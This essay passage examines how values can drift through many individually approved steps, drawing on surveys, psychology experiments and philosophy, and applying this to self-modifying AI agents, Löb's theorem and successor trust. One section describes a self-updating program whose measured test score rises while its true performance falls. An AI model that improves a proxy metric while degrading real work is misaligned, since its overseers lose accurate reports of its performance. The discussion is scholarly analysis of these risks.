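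Four years is also a short time to observe change in a person's values. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Philipp Lersch (2023) analyzed 428 measures of people's attitudes and values from six long-running studies in five countries. He found more room for lasting change in adulthood than the short studies had suggested, though views formed early still mattered.

This affects the premise that the people who take a step approve of it. In the stories of Armstrong and Gandhi, one person holds the old values, approves of the change and then holds the new ones. When opinion changes because one generation replaces another, the people with the old values may never approve. They die, and people who never held those values, like the small son of Mayer's colleague, take their place. The young may approve of their own values, but they did not approve a change from the old ones because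 they never made it.

A sequence like this can drift as far as one made of approved steps, and there is even less reason to call it a process of learning. The elderly may die thinking that the country has gone badly wrong, without anyone having given them a reason to think otherwise. Some of them may still approve in a sense, because they accept that their children should make up their own minds. Same-sex marriage is a better example of a locally endorsed change, because many people who had opposed it came to support it.

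### The belief that people are getting worse

People mostly think that their society's morals have got worse, though one might expect them to see improvement if they approved of each change. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert's *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023) draws on survey answers from about 12.5 million people. Pollsters in the United States asked 177 questions about moral change between 1949 and 2019, and on 84 per cent of them most people said that morality had got worse. People in at least 60 countries share this belief. They attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to new generations being less moral than the ones they replace.

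Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that the decline is an illusion. Pollsters have also asked people for decades how their contemporaries behave, for instance whether others treated them with respect the day before, and the answers have hardly changed. The illusion could arise because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and because unpleasant feelings about the past fade faster than pleasant ones. As this explanation predicts, people don't see the same decline among those they know personally, or in the years before they were born.

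Steady survey answers would prove little if people's standards had slipped along with their behaviour. Someone used to rudeness might call a barely civil neighbour respectful. Experiments with money offer a partial check, because they record what people do. Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 experiments from 1956 to 2017 in which Americans could help a group at some cost to themselves, and found that cooperation rose slightly (*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*).

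Most of the complaints Mastroianni and Gilbert collected are about behaviour, such as a loss of honesty or kindness. Someone who complains that people have become dishonest still thinks honesty matters. People have made such complaints for seventy years, which suggests that some everyday standards have stayed stable while opinion on sex, religion and obedience has changed. The complaints also fit poorly with at least the simplest form of the circularity objection, since holding today's values evidently doesn't make people think well of the present.

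The findings do not show that people disapproved of particular reforms. A woman may welcome equal pay and easier divorce and still feel that people have become more selfish. But popular judgements of change as a whole look unreliable. If most people believe in a general decline that did not happen, their disapproval is poor evidence of moral regress, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more when they report progress.

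### Nine centuries of text

Opinion polls cover less than a century, but a long-term direction in values might take many centuries to appear. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to study earlier values by training language models on old texts. They wanted to find out whether a machine could learn how values change. They worry chatbots that learn present-day values will reinforce those values and so prevent the kind of moral progress that ended slavery.

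They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other documents dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two sizes of an existing model, Llama 3, further on that century's texts, producing 18 models. They then asked the models 5,104 moral questions and reduced the answers to scores on 19 dimensions of value. The result resembles Schwitzgebel's imagined table, with nine dates for a single, mostly English-speaking tradition. A separate analysis of the texts shows religious content peaking in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and falling sharply after the seventeenth.

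ProgressGym tests whether an AI system that meets these centuries one after another can keep up with the values of each century, anticipate those of later ones, and interact with a simulated population whose values it also influences. If values had a steady direction, methods that project past changes forward should anticipate later values better than methods that only keep up with current ones. With one training technique, the projecting methods did better, scoring 29.5 at best against 23.3. With the other, which gave higher scores overall, the methods that only keep up did slightly better, at 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the scores are too close to support either theory of history.

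The models are also doubtful evidence of past values. Llama 3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text before it was trained on any medieval documents, so the thirteenth-century model is a modern model with some medieval training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Even perfect models would represent only the people whose writing survives, and almost no one from the thirteenth century left any.

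A deeper problem is that ProgressGym's measure of progress assumes later values are better. A system scores well on the second and third tasks if it brings values closer to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues describe this as neutral because they make no assumption about which direction is good. But if values had changed at random for nine centuries, a system that correctly guessed the next few changes would score as well as one that had moved values toward justice. The scores for each century could still be useful for Schwitzgebel's purposes if researchers stopped ranking later values as better and looked for values that societies seldom abandon. They would need similar collections from China, India and the Islamic world, preferably from before those regions had much contact with Europe.

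In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and several colleagues later turned to the present, examining records of real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the variety of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. They would expect this if chatbots learn people's beliefs and then feed them back. But the drop could also occur because a new version attracts different users or handles different tasks, and the records don't show whether anyone's values changed.

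## Experiments on gradual change in moral judgement

Histories and surveys record how people's values changed, but nobody can rerun those changes at a different speed. In a laboratory, psychologists can lead one group to a result gradually and present it to another all at once. Mayer's colleague thought Germans put up with many small measures because no single one was shocking enough, but had no such comparison to base this on.

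If people do accept in small steps what they would refuse in a single step, they may be comparing each case only with the last one. Another explanation is that each new case shifts the boundary of a concept such as "unethical". People might also accept a position for no good reason and justify it afterwards.

### Comparing each case with the last

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave people a job similar to an auditor's. Participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but the computer checked one in ten, and they lost $5 if it found they had approved one outside the limit.

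Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups then saw identical estimates for the last six rounds, all about 40 per cent too high. The table gives the share of these that each group approved. (In the second study it covers only the first two of the six rounds.)

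| Study | People | What they earned by approving | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for higher estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | More for higher estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | More for higher estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Nothing, as they received a fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1, but only if the estimate was accurate | 19% | 3% |

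Gino and Bazerman suggest that people use past actions as benchmarks. An auditor who found last year's accounts acceptable will probably accept slightly looser ones this year. The society that moved from 0 to 40 on the scale judged in the same way.

But the task mixes a moral judgement with a visual one. People who watch the estimates climb may honestly believe that the jar holds more. As a check, participants in the second study ended by making their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. So the rise had changed how much people thought the jar held, but not by enough to make $14 look right. In the fourth study, people lost money by approving an inflated estimate and gained nothing, so those who did it were probably making a mistake, not tolerating a cheat.

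Gino and Bazerman think that people partly fail to notice slow changes. Participants in the third study completed word fragments such as "FR___", which could become "fraud" or "fruit". Those who had seen the gradual rise produced fewer words connected with dishonesty, an average of 0.96 against 1.34. If they hadn't noticed anything wrong, they hadn't approved of a change in standards, whereas in the kind of drift that worries philosophers, people see the change and think it is an improvement.

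These results are no longer safe to rely on. In February 2025 Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also wrote that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The Atlantic reports that an internal Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

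Other research on dishonesty has problems too. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš analysed 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate. He also found signs that many studies went unpublished, presumably because they did not produce the hoped-for results. Of 61 articles that reported several results, 11 contained results that were too good to be true.

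### Category boundaries that move

People who warn of a slippery slope often can't say why one step would lead to the next. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed that when people admit a case to a category, they treat it as an example of that category, so similar cases then seem to belong there too.

Suppose a law allows assisted dying for the terminally ill, and doctors take this to mean patients with less than six months to live. A court then allows it for a patient with eight months. A patient with ten months once looked well outside the category, but she now differs by only two months from someone inside it. The theologians extended the permission for lenders in much the same way when they counted a missed profit as a loss.

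Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found that people were more convinced by a slippery slope argument when its first and last cases were more alike, and that this was related to how readily they put the two cases in the same category. If categories stretch like this, such arguments need not be fallacies. It is harder to say how often real institutions move from the first case to the last, because an argument can be convincing even if its prediction is wrong.

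People seem ready to expect that someone who has done wrong will get worse. In the four studies in *On the Highway to Hell*, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro asked people to judge the character of someone who had done something immoral. In the first, participants thought the person more likely to behave immorally in the future than in the past. In the second, merely attempting the act did not have the same effect as committing it. These are beliefs about how people change, so they would be compatible with most wrongdoers improving.

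Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, observed category boundaries moving during a single session. In the last of their seven studies, participants acted as members of a board that decides whether scientists may conduct their research. They judged 240 proposals, which other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. After the first 96, one group began to receive fewer unethical proposals, while the mix stayed the same for the other group.

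The researchers then compared people's first 48 decisions with their last 48. Participants who had seen fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. The other group was no stricter than before.

Levari and colleagues tested the effect more thoroughly with coloured dots. In the first study, 21 students each judged whether 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, were blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purple dots blue. In further studies, this still happened when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and paid them for it. It also happened whether the blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly.

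When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue. If moral judgement works the same way, people become stricter as conduct improves and more lenient as it gets worse. They are still comparing each case with recent ones, but with many of them at once.

A society that always condemns the worst tenth of the conduct it sees could end up with very different moral standards. Suppose that conduct is spread evenly over a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100. At first people condemn everything above 90. Once they have stopped that, the worst tenth of what remains begins at 81, and after another successful campaign it begins at about 73. The tenth campaign is against everything above 35. People at the start may have thought most of this conduct harmless, but each generation sincerely believes it is fighting the worst behaviour around.

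This could be progress, since people surrounded by atrocities may be too busy to attend to lesser wrongs. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good for concepts to expand. But their explanation matters for path dependence because, if the boundary depends only on the conduct people currently see, two societies with the same conduct will draw it in the same place, whatever their histories. The change would also reverse if the old conduct came back, unless laws or institutions had fixed the new boundary.

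Gilbert later studied the belief that morals are declining with Mastroianni, and the earlier study suggests another source for that belief. If people behave better but judge more strictly, they may see as much wrongdoing as before. Their survey answers about how others behave could then stay the same even as behaviour improved.

Independent checks of the ethics experiment would be valuable. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) extended the research to a different age group, but Levari was on the team. On *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page run by the open-research group FORRT, a researcher has nominated the 2018 paper for replication and is looking for collaborators.

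### Finding reasons afterwards

People who cheat usually want to keep seeing themselves as honest. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways they do this, such as telling themselves that nobody was hurt. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) argued in *The slippery slope* that moral disengagement helps people move from small offences to larger ones, because someone who has excused a minor offence can then excuse a slightly worse one.

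Researchers gave people problems to solve for money over several rounds, with opportunities to cheat. According to the researchers' account, quoted by Big Think, the reward for one group rose in stages. Half of this group cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60 per cent cheated in the last, for $2.50. A second group could not cheat until the last round, when only about 30 per cent of them did.

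The difference is large, but it may not be due to the gradual rise in the reward. The gradual group had two earlier rounds to learn that they could get away with cheating. A better comparison would be a group that could cheat for $2.50 in every round. The gradual group also didn't change very much as a whole, because half its members cheated at the first opportunity and that share rose by only 10 points afterwards.

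The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. People may have stopped making excuses, or simply become more afraid of getting caught.

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption if the opportunity came all at once than if they had first committed smaller ones. Perhaps one large lapse is easier to excuse than a series of smaller ones.

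Making excuses for cheating also differs from adopting new values, since people need an excuse only if they still think cheating is wrong. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, came closer to studying values themselves. They recruited 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard, rating their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

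The clipboard was rigged to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which came off when participants turned the page and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

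Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, including those they only claimed to have noticed when the experimenter revealed the trick. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. When the statements had not changed, people mostly defended the view they had marked.

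Many of those who missed a reversal had marked more than a lukewarm opinion. The reversals they accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals made to their most extreme answers. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people who took the survey on current issues noticed more reversals than those who took the one on general principles.

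Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. They also asked several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Or many participants may have had no real opinion to reverse. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to believe this about the country's most prominent moral issues, but they can't rule it out. Asking participants again a month later would have helped, because a return to their original answers would suggest that they had held settled views.

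The failure to notice such switches, which psychologists call choice blindness, has better support than the effect of slowly rising estimates. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that researchers have replicated it in several domains. They add that people may even start to like the rejected option more within seconds of a switch.

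The change in Hall's experiment was not gradual, so it doesn't explain why small steps would succeed where large ones fail. It does make it less useful to ask people why they hold their values. Someone at the end of a long sequence of changes may defend the result fluently and sincerely, but Hall's participants did the same for positions they had reached because a trick with glue had altered their questionnaires.

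### From an hour to several generations

Participants in these experiments typically spend minutes or hours on a task, and most tasks measure what people judge or do at the time. A person can approve a doubtful estimate, or cheat for $2.50, without any change in their values. A single session is too short for the process behind adaptive preferences, in which people's tastes settle after long use.

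The comparison groups are still useful because they show how people who haven't gone through the intermediate steps judge the endpoint. In Gino and Bazerman's design, the people who face a sudden jump stand in for those at the start of a historical sequence. They may not stay representative for long, though. In the first study, their approval rose from 3 per cent in the first inflated round to 37 per cent in the last, although the estimates had stopped rising.

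None of these experiments follows a change over generations. Psychologists have long studied how stories change by passing them along chains of participants. In a moral version, each person could judge a set of cases and then teach a newcomer where to draw the line. After twenty handovers, the experimenters could show the last person's standard to someone who had seen only the original cases and ask whether it was acceptable. They could also run many chains from the same starting point and see whether they arrived at the same standard.

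## Rules that test each change only against the one before

In a chain of handovers, each newcomer learns a standard from one person and has nothing earlier to compare it with. A society that follows a local rule deliberately puts itself in the same position, for some good reasons. People know their own values better than their ancestors' values, they don't need a theory of what the dead would have thought, and they never have to obey a founder who was ignorant of something important. Whether such a rule can also limit the total change over the whole sequence depends on what people must check under it.

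### Limiting the size of each step

The obvious local rule is a cap on how much values may change at once. This only delays the result, because n steps of size s can cover a distance of n × s. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a society with a cap of 1 point takes 31 steps to reach a position that the people at 0 reject, or almost eight centuries if each generation takes one step and lasts 25 years. The delay may be worthwhile, especially for someone who cares about her grandchildren's values but not much about those of people in the distant future.

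Steps that shrink by a fixed proportion do have a limit. If the first step has size a and each later step is r times the one before, where r is less than 1, the total never exceeds

a / (1 − r).

If the first step is 10 points and each later step is half the one before, the total change approaches 20 points. If each step is instead 0.8 times the one before, the total approaches 50 and passes 30 on the fifth step. The total stays within 30, however many steps follow, only if the factor is two-thirds or less.

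Steps that keep getting smaller can still add up to a large change. Suppose the first step is 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3, and so on. The society still passes 30 on the eleventh step, and after a little over twelve thousand steps it has crossed the entire scale. People alive at the thousandth step, which moves them a hundredth of a point, would probably think their values had settled long ago.

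The halving rule works, and it is nearly local, since someone applying it only needs to know the size of the last step. But a revolution that starts the count again at 10 makes another 20 points available. The rule is also very restrictive. By the tenth step, people may move only about a fiftieth of a point, whatever they have learned. Nor can they fully undo an early mistake. If the first 10 points were in the wrong direction, the later steps add up to slightly less than 10, so the society can approach its starting values but never reach them. A factor of 0.8 avoids this problem but lets the society go too far.

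This assumes that people can measure a moral change, but in practice they would have to estimate its size using the values they have at the time. Someone who already accepts nine exceptions to a ban may find a tenth trivial, while the people who introduced the ban would have found it as shocking as the first. The steps would then seem smaller to the people taking them without actually getting smaller.

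### Keeping one commitment exactly

Some rules don't need a scale. Suppose people may change whatever they like, provided that each step leaves a ban on torture exactly as it was. If the ban holds at the start, then by induction it holds after any number of steps. This wouldn't follow if each step only had to leave the ban nearly the same, because small changes can add up. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a similar safeguard for computer programs that modify themselves while running. If every modification must come with a proof, it is possible to prove things about the whole system even as it changes.

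The rule that the ban must be kept has to survive too. Otherwise people could drop the rule at one step and the ban at the next. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this point about artificial agents in *Understanding Trust*: an argument that some property will persist fails unless everything else it relies on persists too. Constitutions have the same problem. Germany's forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, but the article that forbids them doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Lawyers have therefore argued about whether parliament could repeal that article first and then abandon the principles.

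A commitment can also change its meaning while its wording stays the same. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counts as torture only if it is as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure, although the wording of the law against torture had not changed. The old rule against profiting from a loan may also formally remain in force, as Noonan concedes, though it no longer stops anyone from doing so.

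People could guard against this by listing the forbidden acts, but then somebody will invent a method that isn't on the list. They could instead require each generation to understand the ban just as the first generation did. That would work, but it requires knowing what the first generation meant, so the rule would no longer test each change only against the one before.

Preserving one commitment perfectly does not protect any others. The seventh Armstrong could respect a ban on torture while painlessly destroying all life. To keep the endpoint within the recognised values, people would need a list of commitments so complete that any outlook honouring all of them would be recognisable as a morality. It is hard to imagine anyone completing such a list, and a long one would rule out a good deal of progress.

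### When checks are imperfect

Suppose a society takes 100 steps, and each would break its commitment unless a check prevented it. Each check works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 work is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that every check so far has worked falls below one half at the sixty-ninth. To be 99 per cent confident of keeping its commitment through all 100 steps, the society would need checks that each work 99.99 per cent of the time.

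These numbers overstate the risk if most proposals are harmless. If only ten of the hundred would break the commitment, the society has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. But a single failure does more damage under a local rule than elsewhere. An auditor who misses a false entry in March can find it in December, because the receipts still exist. A local rule compares the next change with values that the missed error has already altered, so the error becomes part of the standard.

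Testing each change only against the one before complicates the usual advice to go slowly. Moving 30 points takes three checks in steps of 10, but thirty in steps of 1. If each check has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all succeed is 97 per cent with three checks and 74 per cent with thirty. Smaller steps may be easier to judge, but the error rate per check has to fall tenfold, to one in a thousand, to make up for the extra checks.

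More checkers help if they make different mistakes. If the ten copies that Carlsmith imagined checking his reasoning each caught nine out of ten bad steps, and their failures were independent, only one bad step in ten billion would get past all of them. But copies have read the same books and have the same weaknesses, so an argument that fools one will probably fool most of the others. Giving them a thousand years to think should remove careless errors, though perhaps not the errors they share.

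A check that works perfectly can also let a sequence of changes go wrong if it measures something slightly different from what people care about. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for programs that repeatedly update themselves. For example, a program might solve 20 tasks correctly but too slowly for an automatic test's time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 20. An update then makes it solve one task within the time limit and fail another altogether, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 19. After ten such updates, all of which passed the test without anyone trying to cheat it, the measured score has risen to 10 and the true score has fallen to 10.

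Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal what the program had lost. A society could similarly look every fifty years for the slow effects of its reforms, such as how children who grew up under a new school system turn out as parents. This would catch some mistakes. But the reviewers would judge those effects by the values they had by then, whereas the true score in the proof always means the same thing.

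### Judging how people change their minds

Unlike the rules so far, which test what changes, a rule could test how it changes and accept any new value that people reach by fair means. Such a rule appeals to anyone who expects moral progress to be surprising, because they don't have to say in advance which results are acceptable.

Carlsmith discusses a test that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This test is too strict about such things as love of one's home town. It is also too lenient, because some messages may take hold of people only because of what they say, and so pass the test. Carlsmith worries that a search for full information could run into ideas that reprogram anyone who meets them. The novel that turns altruists into egoists might be an example, since a cookery book would not have the same effect.

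On basic values, anti-realists also need a different reason to distrust someone who could persuade us of anything. The usual reason is that his success doesn't depend on his being right, but they think there is no independent truth about such values for him to be right about.

Even if every step passes the test, the sequence can end far from where it began. An altruist reads the novel and becomes an egoist. She then reads a treatise arguing that her future selves are strangers to her, and stops caring about anything beyond the present hour. Both books changed her through their content. Before she read the first one, she might not have recognised the result as a moral outlook at all.

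In her work on legitimate and illegitimate value change, the researcher Nora Ammann gives weight to whether people determine the change for themselves. A rule along these lines might require that a person can see what is happening to her, slow it down and stop it. That would exclude most brainwashing and the methods of many cults, including some that depend on their message. But whether she stops the change depends on what she values at the time. Gandhi is free to refuse every pill, but by the fiftieth he has only half his original reluctance to kill.

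Ideas about which methods of persuasion are fair can drift too. In the discussion of Armstrong's story, a reader suggested accepting a later set of values if the later self could win an argument with the earlier one. Another asked whether winning by hypnosis would count. The later self might belong to a society that considers hypnosis an ordinary, ethical way to communicate with lesser beings, and thinks slower methods waste resources that could save lives. The first reader then proposed excluding any method that the other party would consider unfair if fully informed. A third objected that this would require working out which facts were morally relevant, and that doing so was a large part of the original problem.

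A society could move from debates to emotional films, then to drugs that increase sympathy, then to hypnosis, and find each method only a little more forceful than the last. To prevent this, it would have to keep its original standard of fairness unchanged, which raises the difficulty about meaning again.

Carlsmith imagines an extreme form of careful supervision, in which a ghostly version of himself has unlimited time, makes copies of itself, and consults anyone who has ever lived or might have lived. When one ghost tries a risky change to its own mind, a crowd of others watches in case something goes wrong. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts. As they become stranger, he grows less confident, and eventually he is no longer sure there is a fact about whether they have gone wrong relative to him. He could decide whether to side with them, but he thinks this would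 be more like creating a standard than discovering one. He therefore does not expect even good supervision to keep the ghosts' values recognisable.

### Wanting a value one does not yet have

A cautious person might allow only changes that she can fully justify by the values she already has. *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Agnes Callard's (2018) book on aspiration, gives a reason to think this rule is too strict. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was, but if it has no rational connection to them, acquiring it is not her own doing.

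Approving of a value doesn't avoid this, because people can only approve of it using values they already have. Callard considers someone who concludes that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a certain kind of political activism. She may be right, but she still doesn't care about it. Someone who joins a gym to acquire a taste for exercise does change herself, but her new preference only serves the value she already placed on health.

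Callard's solution is that a person can be guided by a value she does not yet fully grasp. Suppose a woman enrols in a class on classical music, which she doesn't yet enjoy, because she likes the teacher and suspects that other people hear something she doesn't. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". Part of their force comes from what she cares about now, and the rest will be fully clear only to the person she becomes. That later self therefore sets the standard by which her present efforts succeed or fail. Her present wishes and habits can cause those efforts, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the past.

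If this is right, the cautious rule would prevent drift partly by preventing people from learning to value anything really new. Aspiration also has a safeguard that Gandhi's pills lack. For Callard, people acquire new values of this kind partly through their own effort. The woman in the music class has to work at it and struggle to stay interested, and after a year she may decide that she doesn't find the music worthwhile.

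But this safeguard disappears as she succeeds, and it applies to only one aspiration at a time. Once she loves the music, she may admire the monks who sing some of it and aspire to their discipline. As a nun, she may come to look up to a hermit who has stopped caring about other people. At each stage she looked up to the person she would become next, but when she enrolled in the class she did not look up to the hermit. Callard's account of how someone can rationally acquire a value could be correct at every stage of a sequence that ends outside the recognised values.

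### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

All these rules rely on somebody's judgement, and an appealing alternative is to demand proof. One of Armstrong's readers, writing under the name cousin_it, was amused that Yudkowsky's CEV had run into "Yudkowsky's Löb problem", an obstacle that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

Suppose an artificial agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before it can build a successor with the same policy and axioms, it must prove that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe. It can't approve the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face.

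This looks trivial, since the agent already acts on such proofs, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. It applies to any formal system T that can express ordinary arithmetic. For any statement P:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

If a formal system could prove that any proof it had of "2 + 2 = 5" would be trustworthy, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. An agent that reasons with such a system can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, and after enough generations there may be little reasoning power left.

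In Armstrong's story and Gandhi's, approval comes too easily, but here an agent that doesn't want to change its goals can't approve even a close copy of itself.

The obstacle doesn't apply directly to people, because they don't approve new values by deriving them from axioms. But it also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

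Later work has removed some of the difficulty, and the original paper offered a partial solution. As Nik Weaver reports in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none has less proving power than a level set at the start. Weaver himself suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits. *Working through a small tiling result* handles a simple case by having a program prove that proofs of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly. Its author expects the method to be brittle.

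Most reasoning uses probabilities rather than proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with pointing out, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. He left open whether probabilistic reasoners would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues prove two simple theorems about this question, which they describe as mathematical sketches. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't want to modify that self when given the chance.

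In the first theorem, an agent chooses its whole plan at once, in a world that rewards it only for what it does, not for how it works inside. It never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification and do just as well. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a single calculation makes all the decisions and no earlier self has to trust a later one. In the second theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic. But the proof assumes that the agent's separate choices already fit together well, and Demski and colleagues admit that the result depends too heavily on this assumption.

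Even where agents can supply proofs, requiring them blocks many good changes. Moser and colleagues consider a check that accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, the check never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. A society that held moral reforms to this standard would avoid drift mainly by making very few reforms.

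The theorems in *Understanding Trust* also concern agents whose goals are already definite, so a successor has something to keep. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, took up a harder case, in which an agent has to reason reliably about smarter future versions of itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on this by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem and adds that a human or an artificial agent may not fully understand its own goals. The first Armstrong was in that position when he wished to be more altruistic. He would have had to know what he wanted his successor to preserve before any proof about that successor could have helped him.

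## Rules that look back to the start or ahead to the end

A society that tests each change only against its latest values can end up with any values, even if it applies the test correctly every time. The people at the start could prevent this if they kept some say over later changes. They would need a rule that stops bad sequences of changes and allows good ones, and readers of Armstrong's story proposed several.

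We can try each rule on the same two cases. The harmful one is Armstrong's own sequence, which runs from a wish to be more altruistic to a plan to destroy all life. The other is a series of American reforms. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, made the freed people citizens in 1868, and outlawed segregation in schools and public places between 1954 and 1964. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against interracial marriage. According to Gallup, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021.

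### A veto for the people at the start

The simplest anchored rule forbids any outlook that people with the starting values would reject if they saw it. If A stands for the starting values and C for a later outlook, the rule forbids C whenever f(A, C) < f(A, A), however many outlooks come in between.

Yudkowsky asked in 2004 whether the past should have a veto over the future. Such a veto would rightly block Armstrong's sequence, since the first Armstrong is appalled by the seventh, but it would wrongly block the American reforms. Yudkowsky imagined how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified that federal law imposed one view of black people's status on every state. Even most abolitionists, he thought, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects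 something about the far future to horrify us too, however good that future is.

Choosing the right judge might help. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome CEV predicts and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else and aren't tempted to change the outcome. Ancient Greeks who looked ahead and saw no glorious deaths in battle might rewrite the machine's instructions to bring such deaths back. But if they refused to look on principle, they might miss a programming error that destroyed their world.

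A yes-or-no answer also makes the judge accept or refuse the whole outcome. An abolitionist of 1800 who could reject single items would keep the end of slavery and reject the marriages. If he had to take all or none of it, he might accept the whole outcome.

A milder veto would forbid only outlooks outside the recognised values, which people at the start could not accept as moral outlooks at all. It does better on both cases. An American of 1800 might have called interracial marriage wicked, but could still have seen that the people who permitted it had a morality. The first Armstrong might well deny that a plan to exterminate life expresses a morality. But the milder veto would allow a great deal. Americans today recognise that the slave-owning ancient Romans had a morality, so this veto would not stop the descendants of today's Americans from bringing back slavery.

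### Refusing the first step

The forward-looking rule is to refuse a step, even one you approve of, if you expect it to lead to values you now reject. The reader of Armstrong's story who proposed this rule for CEV saw that it would protect racists from improvement, and thought it would do the same for the devoutly religious. He wanted the procedure to leave room for growth, so that a powerful machine would not serve our "childish foolishness".

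The rule stops Armstrong's sequence, but it also blocks the early steps, which the first Armstrong was probably right to want. Its effect on the American reforms is worse. A veto on the endpoint would have let abolitionists free the slaves and stop before interracial marriage, whereas this rule would have required them to leave slavery alone. Defenders of slavery understood how useful such reasoning was. Before the presidential election of 1864, two New York journalists opposed to Lincoln anonymously published a pamphlet praising racial intermarriage and passed it off as the work of abolitionists.

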